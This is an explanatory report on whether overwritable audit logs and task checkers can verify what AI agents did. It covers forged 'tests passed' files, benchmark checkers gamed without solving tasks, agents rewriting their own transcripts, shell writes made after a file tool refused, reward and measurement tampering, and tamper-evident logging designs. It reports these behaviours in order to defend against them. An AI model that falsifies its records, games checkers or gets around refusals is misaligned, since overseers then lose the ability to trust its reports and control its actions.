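# Whether audit logs that can be overwritten can verify what an AI system did

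## The argument that an overwritable log cannot check the system that writes it

An audit log records what happened on a computer system so that people can later find out who did what. Operators of servers, banks and hospitals have relied on such logs for decades, and they are now used for AI agents too. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or a database. It can edit files, send emails or make payments while nobody watches, so anyone who later wants to check its behavior has to rely on the records left behind. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) lists audit trails among the mechanisms that would help outsiders check what AI developers claim about their systems. But an agent's records are often stored where the agent, or the software that runs it, can overwrite them.

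That software is the harness. A language model only produces text; the harness runs the model, carries out the tool calls in that text, and usually writes the account of the run. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are coding tools that each consist of a harness around a model. A record is anything someone keeps of a run and reads afterwards, such as a log, a transcript, a file or the stored state of a database. In software testing, an oracle is the procedure that decides whether behaviour was correct. Here, it does so by reading a record or a state.

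### A results file

Suppose someone tells an agent to fix a program that fails its tests, then run the tests and save the outcome in a results file. When the agent stops, a short script accepts the work if the file contains the words "tests passed" and rejects it otherwise. The file is the record and the script is the oracle.

If the agent finds and repairs the bug, the test program writes "tests passed" into the file. If the agent never finds the bug, it can write those two words into the file itself with a single shell command. The two files match byte for byte, and the script accepts both.

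The second run need not involve any intent to deceive. An agent that writes "tests passed" because it expects the tests to pass leaves the same file as one that lies. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, observes that agents often report success too early, and therefore never lets an agent certify that it has completed a task. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a related state, an operation "claimed but not performed", which operating systems never had to handle.

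### The argument in steps

The example generalises. The argument has two premises, and the rest follows from them:

1. The oracle's verdict depends only on the record. If two runs leave the same record, they get the same verdict.
2. The system under audit can write any record that an honest run would have left, including when it has misbehaved.
3. So for every honest run that the oracle accepts, there is a possible dishonest run with the same record.
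4. So the oracle accepts both runs or rejects both, and its verdict cannot separate them.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a related formal result under an explicit model. The informal argument already shows that a popular remedy, using a more capable reader, would fail. A human expert or a second language model in place of the script would still receive the same bytes from both runs. An oracle that rejected every file containing "tests passed" would not help either, because it would also reject the honest run.

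A stricter oracle can also help by making the second premise harder to satisfy. If the script requires the full test output, with timings and intermediate values, a forger has to invent more and keep it all consistent. If the output must include a number that only a working program could compute, and the script can check that number, the agent cannot produce the record of an honest run without doing the work. Ordinary logs seldom have this property, because they consist mostly of text reporting that something happened, and a language model can easily produce plausible text.

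The simplest way to defeat the second premise is to move the file to a separate machine where the agent has no account. The agent submits its code to that machine, which runs tests the agent cannot touch and writes the result. The agent can still write "tests passed" in its own folder, but the script no longer reads that folder. Honest and dishonest runs now leave different records, so the argument fails at step 2. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a scheme for collecting agents' session logs, likewise keeps the log store and the signing key out of reach of the tools that the agent can call.

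Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) had the same need in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, where they wanted to know whether their attacks on four agents had succeeded. Searching the agents' replies for keywords would have revealed little about the state of the machine, and an agent's later actions might undo an attack's effect before anyone looked. So the researchers used a Linux facility called eBPF to attach small monitoring programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system. These programs observed file writes and network traffic as they happened. The researchers extended them to follow every child process and container that an agent started, whose activity the monitor would otherwise have missed. The second premise is false for this monitor, at least as long as the agent has no control over the kernel.

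### Replaceable by whom

A record is replaceable by a party if that party can swap it for another without a reader being able to tell. For example, the result on the separate test machine is replaceable by that machine's administrator but not by the agent. Zhao similarly argues that, for evidence in general, whether a reader can trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it.

A company that runs an agent mostly wants a log that the agent cannot alter. Its insurer, or a court, also has to consider whether the company could alter it. According to an individual draft submitted to the IETF, the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, an operator can change the audit logs it controls, and no third party attests to them. Moving a log from the agent's folder to the company's server therefore addresses the company's concern but not the insurer's.

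This report uses "forgery class" to mean the set of actions by which someone can falsify a record. Two records share a class if the same access is enough to falsify both. The term is not established in work on logs, and the nearest usage concerns other kinds of forgery. Cryptographers rank forged signatures by how much the forger can achieve, and *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of fake identity documents, sorts such documents into four classes by the forger's capability, from photographs of a screen to whole documents made with generative models.

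Records that the same account can overwrite count for little more than one piece of evidence. Suppose the agent's folder holds the results file, a transcript of the session and a saved copy of the test output, and all three agree. The agent could rewrite all of them with one shell command, so their agreement adds little to the evidence from the results file alone. A fourth record, kept on the test machine where the agent's account cannot change it, would add a good deal.

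### What can be wrong with a record

"The log is reliable" can mean several things, and the mechanisms that protect one of them often do nothing for the others. Integrity means that the record has not changed since someone wrote it. Completeness means that everything that should be in it is in it. Truth at writing means that what went into the record matched what happened at the time. Each can fail while the other two hold, as three variants of the results file show:

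- The tests fail, the harness logs the failure correctly, and a day later somebody edits the line to "passed". The log was complete and true when written. Only integrity has failed.
- The agent runs the tests twice. The first run fails, the second passes, and the harness logs only the second. Nobody edits the file and its one line is true, but it is incomplete.
- The tests run once and fail, and the harness writes one line about that run, with the word "passed". No event is missing and nobody touches the file afterwards. The line was false from the start.

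Common usage is looser than this. *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, a 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer on Schneier on Security, uses "integrity" to mean that information is accurate as well as unaltered, and counts faulty sensor readings as integrity failures. That is reasonable for a general essay, but in an audit it obscures the third variant, where a perfectly preserved file is false. Accountants draw a distinction closer to what an auditor of agents needs. Zhao explains that the auditing standard ISA 315 separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded).

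There are three kinds of error: omission, which leaves something out; rewrite, which changes something; and fabrication, which records something that never happened. Which property an error breaks depends on when it occurs. If a harness never logs a command, the record is incomplete. If the harness logs the command and someone later deletes the line, the record also loses its integrity. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of the records that agent harnesses write, finds these errors by comparing the harness's record with a ledger that a separate process keeps outside the harness's control. An entry found only in the ledger is an omission from the record, while one found only in the record is a rewrite or a fabrication.

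Drafts of new standards require several of these properties at once. The first goal of IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft format for records of agent conversations, is to assure people that a recording they are shown matches the conversation that occurred. This requires both integrity and truth at writing, and cryptography is far better at ensuring integrity.

### What hashes and signatures contribute

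A cryptographic hash is a function that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the file produces an entirely different string. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string, so the string identifies the file. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

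The signer computes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a message the signer never signed.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks protections for agents' records on this basis. At level 0, anyone can change entries without detection. At level 1, the log only accepts additions. At level 2, a hash chain links the entries, and at level 3, the log carries signatures that third parties can check without relying on the original system. The ranking is useful, but it covers only integrity.

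A seal is a hash chain, checksum or signature that a writer computes over its own record. Its protection is limited when the writer is the party under audit. A harness that writes a false "tests passed" can hash and sign the line, and every later check will succeed because the line has not changed since it was signed. The harness can also discard an entire hash chain, compute a new one over a different history and sign that without detection, unless someone else holds a hash from the old chain. *Hearsay* states that a seal "does not bind the writer".

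An intruder who takes over the machine gains the same control over the log as the system that writes it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident agent logs, acknowledges that its logging system cannot guarantee that new entries are true once an attacker fully controls the host. It can only preserve the history from before the break-in and reveal changes to it.

### The reference monitor

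Operating-system designers faced the same underlying problem of how to check what a program does when the program may be hostile. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach a resource. He required that the programs it governs be unable to tamper with it, that the system invoke it on every access, and that it be small and simple enough for people to verify that it works.

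Li and colleagues use these demands to test the protections in current agents. Rules in the prompt, such as an instruction to stay in one folder, fail all three. The model may not follow the rule, other text in the model's input can override it, and nobody can prove what a neural network will do with it. An instruction to keep an honest log has the same weaknesses because it is also just text in the prompt.

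Checks outside the model do better, but only if the system invokes them every time, a condition that is easy to miss. Gemini CLI's file tool refuses to write outside the agent's workspace. When Li and colleagues gave a real model the task of writing a file there, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. A logger attached only to the file tool would have recorded the refusals and missed the writes. *Agentic process evidence* warns of the same gap in its own collector, which records only the calls that reach it. A session that never reached the collector is absent from the record, and the paper does not allow an auditor to count that absence as a pass.

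### How agents keep their logs

Mature operating systems come reasonably close to meeting Anderson's demands for their logs. The kernel writes some audit trails itself. Ordinary programs write other logs, but the kernel protects the files. An administrator can mark a file as append-only, restrict who may write to the log directory, or impose mandatory access control, meaning rules that a program cannot waive for itself. An administrator can usually lift these protections and replace the logs, but an ordinary program cannot.

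Most agents in 2026 lack even this. Pirch and colleagues surveyed open agents of the OpenClaw type, which are personal assistants that run on a user's own machine and accept add-ons called skills. Most of these agents keep a plain-text JSON log that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. The researchers then tried to tamper with the logs of four such agents by sending them messages over a chat channel. They succeeded against OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw but failed against Nanobot, possibly because they had switched on its optional sandbox. The test favored the attacker, since one success in up to three attempts counted. Still, the attacks worked even on IronClaw, a version built for security, and NemoClaw, which wraps the whole agent in a container.

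Coding agents come from larger companies with more control over the design, but their transcripts are little better protected. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their own transcripts in "bypass" mode, which omits the approval prompts and sandboxing of the stricter modes. Gemini CLI refused because of a filter on one kind of shell syntax, not because the transcript was protected. The researchers were testing whether a boundary exists, so their results show that these agents can rewrite their records but not how often they would.

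When a user resumes a closed session, the harness reloads the transcript into the model's input. In the same experiments, the researchers inserted a forged record in the transcript's own format. All three tools loaded it as though the user had written it, in eight of eight runs each, but ignored a record in the wrong format. An overwritable transcript can therefore mislead the agent in its next session as well as a later auditor. The attack requires write access to the user's files, which a coding agent normally has.

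These findings fit the broader survey in *Auditable Agents*, which found integrity protection nearly absent from existing agent systems. Plain log files are easy to read and store, and developers probably designed most of them for debugging, where the writer has no reason to falsify entries.

### Forgeable evidence is still evidence

An obvious objection is that the argument proves too much. Almost any receipt, contract, bank statement or signed letter could be forged, yet courts and accountants use them every day. According to Zhao, before taking on an engagement under the international standard ISAE 3000, a practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable. Neither question requires evidence that nobody could forge. Brundage and colleagues likewise call a claim "verifiable" when they expect evidence to bear on how likely it is to be true,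 without requiring proof.

The objection is right. Ordinary documents work as evidence because forging them takes effort, other people hold copies, and forgers face punishment if caught. So the question to ask of any record is who can forge it, how much effort that would take, and how likely the forger is to be caught and punished.

Records are harder to forge when several systems write them. Zhao constructs a teaching case in which an agent emails a document to an outside recipient. The authorization server logs a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logs the sending at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logs the delivery at 10:02:15, with a hash of the attachment that matches the hash in the other two records. A forger would need access to all three systems to fake the history of that email, and the agent controls only one.

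How often agents leave such scattered traces is disputed. In *The Entity That Acts Cannot Attest*, the newsletter writer theunattestedagent argues that human employees leave them without trying, in badge logs, email records and network logs they do not control, whereas an agent can make ten tool calls in two seconds in one session on one platform. This seems overstated for agents that deal with the outside world, since a payment still passes through a bank and an email through a mail server. But it fairly describes a coding agent working in a folder on one machine, which is the situation with the results file.

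The strength of a forgeable record as evidence depends on how often a failed run would leave the same record as a successful one. Suppose that, before opening the results file, an auditor thinks the agent is equally likely to have fixed the program or not. A successful run always leaves "tests passed" in the file, and a failed run leaves the same words with probability *f*. By Bayes' rule, the odds of success after the auditor reads those words are 1 to *f*. If *f* is 0.02, the odds are 50 to 1, which is good evidence by most standards. If *f* is 1, the odds are still even, so the auditor has learned nothing from the file.

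The probability *f* is the product of two others: the probability that the agent submits a false "tests passed" after a failure, deliberately or by mistake, and the probability that the false entry goes through unnoticed. The second is small if the file sits on a separate, well-guarded machine, whatever the agent is like, but close to 1 if the file sits in the agent's own folder. In that case, the record's value depends entirely on how rarely the agent writes false results. The agent may well do so rarely. Li and colleagues found that real models often prevented harm through their own habits, such as rereading a file before changing it, where no mechanism would have prevented it. But an auditor who relies on such habits needs evidence of them from outside the file.

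## Task checkers that read a state the agent can change

The script that looks for "tests passed" in a results file is a small version of the programs AI developers use on a large scale to determine whether an agent completed a task. Such a program is an oracle, usually called a checker or a verifier. A benchmark for agents is a collection of tasks, each with a starting environment and a checker. The checker reads what the agent's run left behind, such as files, test results, a database or the transcript, and returns pass or fail. In training environments, that verdict becomes a reward, and training makes whatever earned the reward more likely. If an agent can get a pass without doing the task, training will tend to teach it to get passes that way.

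Benchmarks differ in what their checkers read and in how an agent can change it:

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the checker reads | How the agent can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Customer service, for example at an airline or a bank | The dialogue, and the database before and after the run | By writing messages and calling the tools it has been given |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing bugs in real software | The repaired code, by running tests inside it | By editing the code |
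| Terminal-Bench | Work on the command line | The files on the machine at the end | With any shell command |

The official checkers for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench ran their tests in a container that the agent or its code could modify, and relied on the output. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of checkers that AI agents write, cites an exploit that scored 100% on both benchmarks without solving any tasks.

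Checkers can also accept failed runs without any tampering. Zhang and colleagues tested deliberately faulty runs on 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. On 24 of them, the correct solution changes nothing in the database, so the database comparison accepts an agent that does nothing. On 23 of these, the empty run gets full marks. On another 33 tasks, the checker accepted at least one run with a missing step or a slightly wrong value, and it caught only 53% of such runs on average. The previous section's argument applies here even without forgery, because a good run and a bad one leave the same record.

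### Fake diamonds

Researchers worried about this problem before language models could act as agents. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) studied agents that learn by maximizing a reward. They distinguished the reward the designer intends from the reward the agent observes, and pointed out that an agent can illegitimately raise the observed reward in two ways. It can change the program that computes the reward, like an agent that edits the script, or it can falsify the information the program receives, like an agent that edits the results file.

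One example of falsified information is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The reward program counts the diamonds visible in a goal area, but its view covers only four squares at a time. Each visit to a particular square elsewhere on the grid adds a fake diamond to that view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four squares of the view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal.

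In simplified notation, the observation is *O* = *O*(*S*; *Θ*), where *S* is the state of the world and *Θ* describes how the world shows up on camera. Honest work changes *S*, while tampering changes *Θ*. A reward program that receives only the latest *O* cannot distinguish a change in *S* from a change in *Θ*.

When the agent on the grid tampers with the camera, it blocks its own view, because it navigates with the same camera. Everitt and colleagues note that the incentive to tamper is stronger when the agent and the reward program have separate sources of information. An audit log is usually a separate source, and few agents need it to do their work, so an agent can usually falsify it without making its own work harder.

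*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examined what a model that predicts camera footage could reveal about tampering. The best-known version of the problem has a diamond in a guarded vault. As *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* summarizes it, one model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given plan, and a planner searches for plans after which the video should still show the diamond. One such plan is to put a screen with a picture of a diamond in front of the camera, so that the video looks fine even if the diamond is gone. But a model that predicts the video correctly may well have represented the screen somewhere in its calculations, and Christiano and colleagues wanted a way to train the model to report such facts.

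ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up from 2022, suggests finding the explanation for why the diamond appears on video when nobody has tampered with the camera, then testing whether that explanation still applies in a new case. If the diamond appears for some other reason, something may be wrong with the camera. ARC called this a "vague hope" at the time.

### Detecting tampered measurements

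*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets for experiments on measurement tampering, in which an AI system manipulates several measurements so that together they suggest a success that never happened. One dataset represents a vault as a list in a short Python program and a diamond as an object in that list. A "robber" and a "protector" each do a few things to the vault. The program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness of any object in it, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

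In one example, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has replaced the functions that report the shine and the description. All three measurements are positive although the diamond is gone. The researchers call this a fake positive. In a real positive, all three measurements are positive and the diamond is still there.

The task is to tell real positives from fake ones without being told which examples are fake. The researchers first train a language model to predict the measurements from the program's text. They then try to turn it into a detector, using a trusted set of simple programs in which no tampering occurs and an untrusted set in which it might. One technique trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to tell trusted cases from untrusted ones where the measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests that only some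 of the measurements were tampered with, and the hope is that the classifier will also detect tampering that affected all of them. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. The paper's text describes them as well short of a model trained on the true answers, but its summary table describes them as close to it. A second dataset contains stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and sometimes plans to fool the auditor, for example with a fake bank website. The technique based on disagreement did best there but was far from perfect. On the dataset closest to current practice, which asks whether a function that passes its tests is correct, no technique closed much of the gap, and the simple baselines beat the more elaborate methods. That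 dataset also lacks cases where a failed attempt at tampering leaves strong evidence, which the researchers consider a serious departure from realism.

These experiments are only a partial guide to real agents, because the researchers constructed the fake positives instead of training a model that learned to produce them. The detectors also read the whole program as well as the measurements, and two programs with identical measurements still have different texts. The argument's first premise, that the verdict depends only on what the system can forge, therefore does not hold for these detectors. For an agent, the equivalent of the program text is the list of its actions, which an auditor usually gets from the transcript, so this kind of detection needs a transcript that the agent cannot rewrite.

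### The missing identity check

Veritas, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, has a coding agent write a checker for each task. The coding agent receives the task description and the starting state but no solution or attempt at the task. In one τ²-bench banking task, a simulated customer, Yuki Nakamura, asks whether her spending qualifies her for a rebate on her credit card's annual fee. A correct run verifies her identity, looks at her transactions, tells her that she qualifies, and leaves her application for another card in the database.

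To make a faulty run, the researchers took a successful one and deleted both the agent's tool call that logged the identity check and the tool's reply. They left everything else unchanged, including the date of birth and address that the customer gave when asked. The database then had no record of the verification, and the benchmark's official checker rejected the run.

The researchers then compared two generated checkers. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, wrote one that accepted as proof of identity either a new entry in the database's verification history or a dialogue in which the agent asks for identity details and the customer supplies some. This checker passed the run because the dialogue still contained the date of birth. The checker from Veritas accepted only the database entry and rejected the run, agreeing with the official verdict.

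Veritas reached a different result because of a rule in its instructions. If comparing the state before and after the run can settle a requirement, Veritas must go by that comparison, even if the dialogue contradicts it. It uses the dialogue only for requirements that the state can't settle, such as whether the agent looked up the customer's transactions. Zhang and colleagues justify the rule on the grounds that a dialogue is easy to fake, since an agent can write that it has canceled a booking without canceling it. They added the rule after noticing that some generated checkers accepted runs whose dialogue contradicted the database.

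The case illustrates the rule well, but there is little evidence that the rule improves checkers in general. The researchers measured agreement with the official verdicts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On τ²-bench, Veritas scored 0.787 and plain OpenCode scored 0.563. Removing the whole block of instructions that contains the rule lowered Veritas's score only to 0.726. That drop of 0.061 is smaller than the 0.083 difference between two runs of another system with no changes between them, and some of it may come from losing the other instructions in the block.

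The database entry is also a problem because the agent itself creates it, using the tool call that the researchers deleted. In the faulty run, the agent asked for the customer's details and received them, but didn't log the check. The bank may well require the log entry, in which case rejecting the run is right. But an agent could also make the opposite error and call the logging tool without asking the customer anything. The database would then contain the entry, and a checker that relies on it would count the customer as verified, unless the tool itself compares her details with her account. None of the three runs that the researchers used for this task covers that possibility.

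The rule works better for a canceled booking. An airline booking is more or less an entry in the airline's database, so marking it as canceled with the airline's tool cancels it. This depends on the agent having to go through the tool. If it could edit the database directly, it might change the status to "canceled" without releasing the seat or starting the refund, and a checker that read only the status would miss the problem.

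### A secret on another machine

One way to repair a checker is to require something the agent can have only if it did the work. *ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses such a checker for agents that test the security of web applications, because those agents could not reliably judge their own success. The checker plants random secrets in a test application, for instance in a file. The agent submits what it finds, and the checker reports only whether the submission matches.

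The application and the checker run on one machine. The agent runs on another and has no direct access to the first machine's files or database. Some tasks count as successful when the application sends a signal to a listening program. Network rules prevent the agent from contacting that program itself, so any signal the program receives must have come from the application.

Guessing almost never works if the secrets are long enough. If a secret has *n* random bits and the agent knows nothing about it, *k* guesses have at most a *k*/2<sup>*n*</sup> chance of success. With 128 bits and a million guesses, this is about 3 × 10<sup>−33</sup>. Guessing therefore adds almost nothing to *f*, the probability from the previous section that a failed run leaves the same record as a successful one.

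A correct submission still does not show how the agent got the secret. The agent could have found a copy left in the wrong folder or reached the secret through a mistake in the network rules. The method also suits tasks where success means finding something, not tasks like canceling a booking, which produce no secret. Sometimes a designer could add one, though. In the banking task, the simulated customer could hold a random code that she gives only when asked, and the bank's tool could refuse to log a verification without it. If the agent had no other way to read the code, the database entry would show that it had asked.

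Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents improve, since a capable enough agent may find ways around most defenses. They prefer to design agents that have no incentive to tamper. That may be the better long-term aim for a developer, but it gives little help to an outside auditor, who cannot determine an agent's incentives from a database. With isolation, someone can at least inspect the network rules.

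### A second look at the screen

*Task-State Governance* describes a separate verifier for agents that work through graphical interfaces. When an agent reports that it has finished, the verifier takes fresh screenshots and checks that the requested change is visible and that records the user marked as protected still show their old values. It also looks for evidence that the change happened during the run, so that a value that was already there is not counted as the agent's work. The verifier does not see the agent's reasoning, which might bias its judgment.

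In a test of 36 tasks, the system met every applicable requirement on 21, compared with 18 for an agent that worked directly from screenshots and 17 for one that planned its steps first. A separate evaluation program with access to the applications' internal state scored the results, rather than the system's own visual verifier. The system led by only three or four tasks and differs from the other two in more than its verifier, so it is hard to say how much the verifier contributed. The system took about 2.2 times as long as the agent that worked directly from screenshots.

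GPT-5.6-sol played every role in the system, so if it misreads a date while acting, it may misread the same date while verifying. The researchers acknowledge that separating the roles does not remove such shared errors. Using a different model as the verifier would probably help, but not if the screen is false. In this system the agent can only click, type and scroll like a human user, which limits how it can alter the display. An agent with a shell on the same machine could in principle open a fake page for the verifier to capture. The fresh screenshot is good evidence as long as the agent can't control what produces the display.

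### Receipts for every claim

In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) proposes evidence-carrying termination, in which an agent may declare a task complete only if it can support each part of its answer with an entry from a ledger of tool calls. Suppose the task is to find how much a shop refunded a customer in March. The agent submits a certificate stating that the total is $180, the sum of the amounts in entries 4, 7 and 9. A program that uses no language model then checks that those entries exist, that the tool calls succeeded, that they concern the right customer and month, and that the amounts add up to $180. If any check fails, the agent has to continue.

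The program accepts only calculations from a fixed list, such as sums, differences and rankings, so that it can repeat them exactly. It compares the ledger's hash with the one in the certificate to check that the certificate belongs to that ledger. It also checks for required answers using a list the agent did not write, so the agent cannot pass by leaving out the hard parts.

Liu tested the method on 36 tasks with eight kinds of fault each, such as a missing answer or a reference to a ledger entry that did not exist. The method accepted none of the 288 faulty cases, while the main comparison system, a critic taken from existing software, accepted 252. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because Liu designed the faults to match the checks and the critic was very permissive. A stronger comparison system, a language model that read the full record, accepted 56 faulty cases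 but also rejected 18 of the 36 correct ones. Liu's method rejected no correct cases.

In a second experiment, agents started from deliberately incomplete work and could continue with it. Agents under Liu's method stopped too early in 0 of 66 runs, compared with 40 of 66 under the existing software's full controller and 18 of 66 with the language model as critic. The stricter rule did not reduce the number of completed tasks. Across runs from complete and incomplete starting points, Liu's method reached a supported answer in 97 of 132 and the controller in 92. All the tasks used invented data and simulated tools, so it is still unclear how well the method handles answers that no simple calculation can reproduce.

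The guarantee that an accepted certificate provides depends on the ledger. Liu assumes that the list of required answers is adequate and that the component that turns tool calls into ledger entries does so faithfully. If both assumptions hold, someone can reconstruct every required claim from the ledger. If the component is malicious, it can fill the ledger with invented entries that agree with one another and pass every check, and the hash does not prevent this.

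The method stops an agent from citing a ledger entry that does not exist, but it does not stop whoever writes the ledger from adding a false entry. If the harness writes the ledger, the method protects a company that worries only about the model, but it protects the company's insurer much less.

### When a state is better evidence than a log

Veritas ranks evidence by kind, with state above dialogue. Ranking it by who can write it would be safer. Both rankings give the same result for a canceled booking, because the agent can write anything in the dialogue but can change the database only through the airline's tools. The rankings differ for the identity check, because the agent writes both its side of the dialogue and the database entry, and the entry takes one more tool call. The customer's messages may even be better evidence than the entry, since the agent does not write them.

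Trusting the state over the log gives the wrong answer for the results file. Suppose the harness keeps its transcript on a separate machine, and the agent writes "tests passed" into the file without running any tests. The file, which is part of the state, shows a success, but the transcript, which is a log, shows the command that wrote those words. To reject this run, a checker must trust the log over the state. On Terminal-Bench the checker never receives the transcript, so it cannot compare the two.

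A state also keeps no history. If an agent changes a protected record and later changes it back, the final database is the same as if the agent had never touched it. Only a log of the changes could reveal both edits. Someone could also replace the current database with an old copy, which is a separate problem with its own defenses.

Even a file that the agent wrote can be good evidence if the checker tests what the file does instead of reading what it contains. Zhang and colleagues describe a task in which an agent must write a program that locates damage in a plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment includes a placeholder program that always returns the center of the plate. OpenCode's checker tested only whether the output had the right form, and it accepted the placeholder. The checker from Veritas selected three points, simulated damage at each, and required a result within 3 cm.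 The placeholder was 5.7 cm off at the first point and failed, while the reference solution found all three. The agent's control over the program's contents does not help it pass such a test, provided that it cannot learn the three points in advance or interfere with the machine that runs the test.

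## Forward-secure logs: protecting entries written before a break-in

An auditor can catch an agent that types "tests passed" into a results file by comparing the file with a log of the agent's commands, but only if nobody has altered the log. The simplest protection against alteration is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>i−1</sub>, entry<sub>i</sub>)

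Here *H* is the hash function and *h*<sub>0</sub> is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros.

### Repairing a broken chain

Suppose a log has three entries, and a forger wants to change the second. The table uses made-up hashes, much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original log | After the edit | After recomputing the hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran the tests (a41c) | Ran the tests (a41c) | Ran the tests (a41c) |
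| 2 | 3 tests failed (7e09) | 0 tests failed (7e09) | 0 tests failed (19f6) |
| 3 | Session closed (d25b) | Session closed (d25b) | Session closed (5c80) |

After the edit, an auditor who hashes "0 tests failed" together with a41c gets 19f6. The log has 7e09 there, so the auditor knows that something is wrong. But the forger can do the same calculation. They replace 7e09 with 19f6, then use 19f6 to recompute the hash for entry 3, which changes from d25b to 5c80. Every hash in the last column is now correct. The forger needed no secret, because *H* is public, and an ordinary computer can repair a log of a million entries this way in a few seconds at most.

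The auditor could still detect the forgery if someone had kept a copy of d25b where the forger could not change it. Without a secret or an outside copy, a hash chain reveals tampering only if the forger fails to recompute the hashes.

*BioFirewall* (2026), which screens AI agents' genome designs for biosecurity risks, keeps a hash-chained log that reveals accidental damage and tampering by ordinary users. The paper acknowledges that anyone with administrative control of the system can rewrite the log from any point and recompute the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which decides which tool calls an agent may make, acknowledges the same limit.

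### Adding a key

One remedy is to make the calculation depend on a secret. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that a program computes from a message and a secret key. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid tag without the key. Unlike a digital signature, a MAC uses the same key to make and check tags, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one.

*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) presents a design for agents that work in long loops. The design protects its log with a MAC, and the paper proves that an adversary without the key cannot alter entries undetected. But the logger needs the key to write each new entry, so an intruder who takes over the logging machine can usually find the key there. If one key covers the whole log, the intruder can then forge every entry back to the first.

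In a 1997 technical report, *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed changing the key as time passes, so that a stolen key would be useless for forging older entries. They called this property forward integrity. As Ma and Tsudik describe it in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), the scheme divides time into periods, and the logger numbers and tags the entries within each one. At the end of a period, the logger adds a special entry giving the number of entries in that period, so that missing entries can be detected. It then switches to a new key.

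Logs of this kind remain a building block for newer systems, including *VCT* (2026), which produces verifiable transcripts of conversations with language models.

### A new key for every entry

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) proposed a design that changes the key after every entry. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) is the journal version. Schneier and Kelsey had in mind devices such as electronic wallets, which hold money and contact a bank only occasionally. The wallet keeps the log, and the bank's computer, the trusted machine, eventually checks it.

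The design works as follows:

1. Before logging starts, the logging machine generates a random secret, *A*<sub>0</sub>, and sends it to the trusted machine, encrypted and signed. The trusted machine confirms receipt. An intruder therefore cannot delete the whole log later and claim that it never existed.
2. For entry *j*, the logging machine derives an encryption key from the current secret and the entry's type, *W*<sub>j</sub>: *K*<sub>j</sub> = hash("Encryption Key", *W*<sub>j</sub>, *A*<sub>j</sub>). It uses this key to encrypt the entry's data, *D*<sub>j</sub>.
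3. It extends a hash chain over the encrypted data: *Y*<sub>j</sub> = hash(*Y*<sub>j−1</sub>, *E*<sub>K<sub>j</sub></sub>(*D*<sub>j</sub>), *W*<sub>j</sub>).
4. It computes a MAC on the new link of the chain: *Z*<sub>j</sub> = MAC<sub>A<sub>j</sub></sub>(*Y*<sub>j</sub>). The finished entry consists of the type, the encrypted data, *Y*<sub>j</sub> and *Z*<sub>j</sub>.
5. It derives the next secret, *A*<sub>j+1</sub> = hash("Increment Hash", *A*<sub>j</sub>), and permanently erases *A*<sub>j</sub> and *K*<sub>j</sub>.

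Nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards, so someone who learns *A*<sub>10</sub> can compute *A*<sub>11</sub> and every later secret, but not *A*<sub>9</sub>. The trusted machine still has *A*<sub>0</sub>, so it can compute every secret and check every tag. It can also give a reviewer the encryption keys for certain entries, which lets the reviewer read those entries but not forge them.

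To check entry *j* on its own, the trusted machine has to derive every earlier secret first. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) lists this as a practical limitation of the design. It matters little for a server, which can compute a million hashes in about a second.

### What an intruder can and cannot do

Suppose an intruder takes over the logging machine just after it has written entry *t* and erased *A*<sub>t</sub>. The intruder finds *t* entries and the secret *A*<sub>t+1</sub>. (An intruder who arrives slightly earlier, before the machine erases *A*<sub>t</sub>, can also forge entry *t*.)

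| Action | Entries up to *t* | Entries after *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Read the data | Impossible without the erased keys | Possible |
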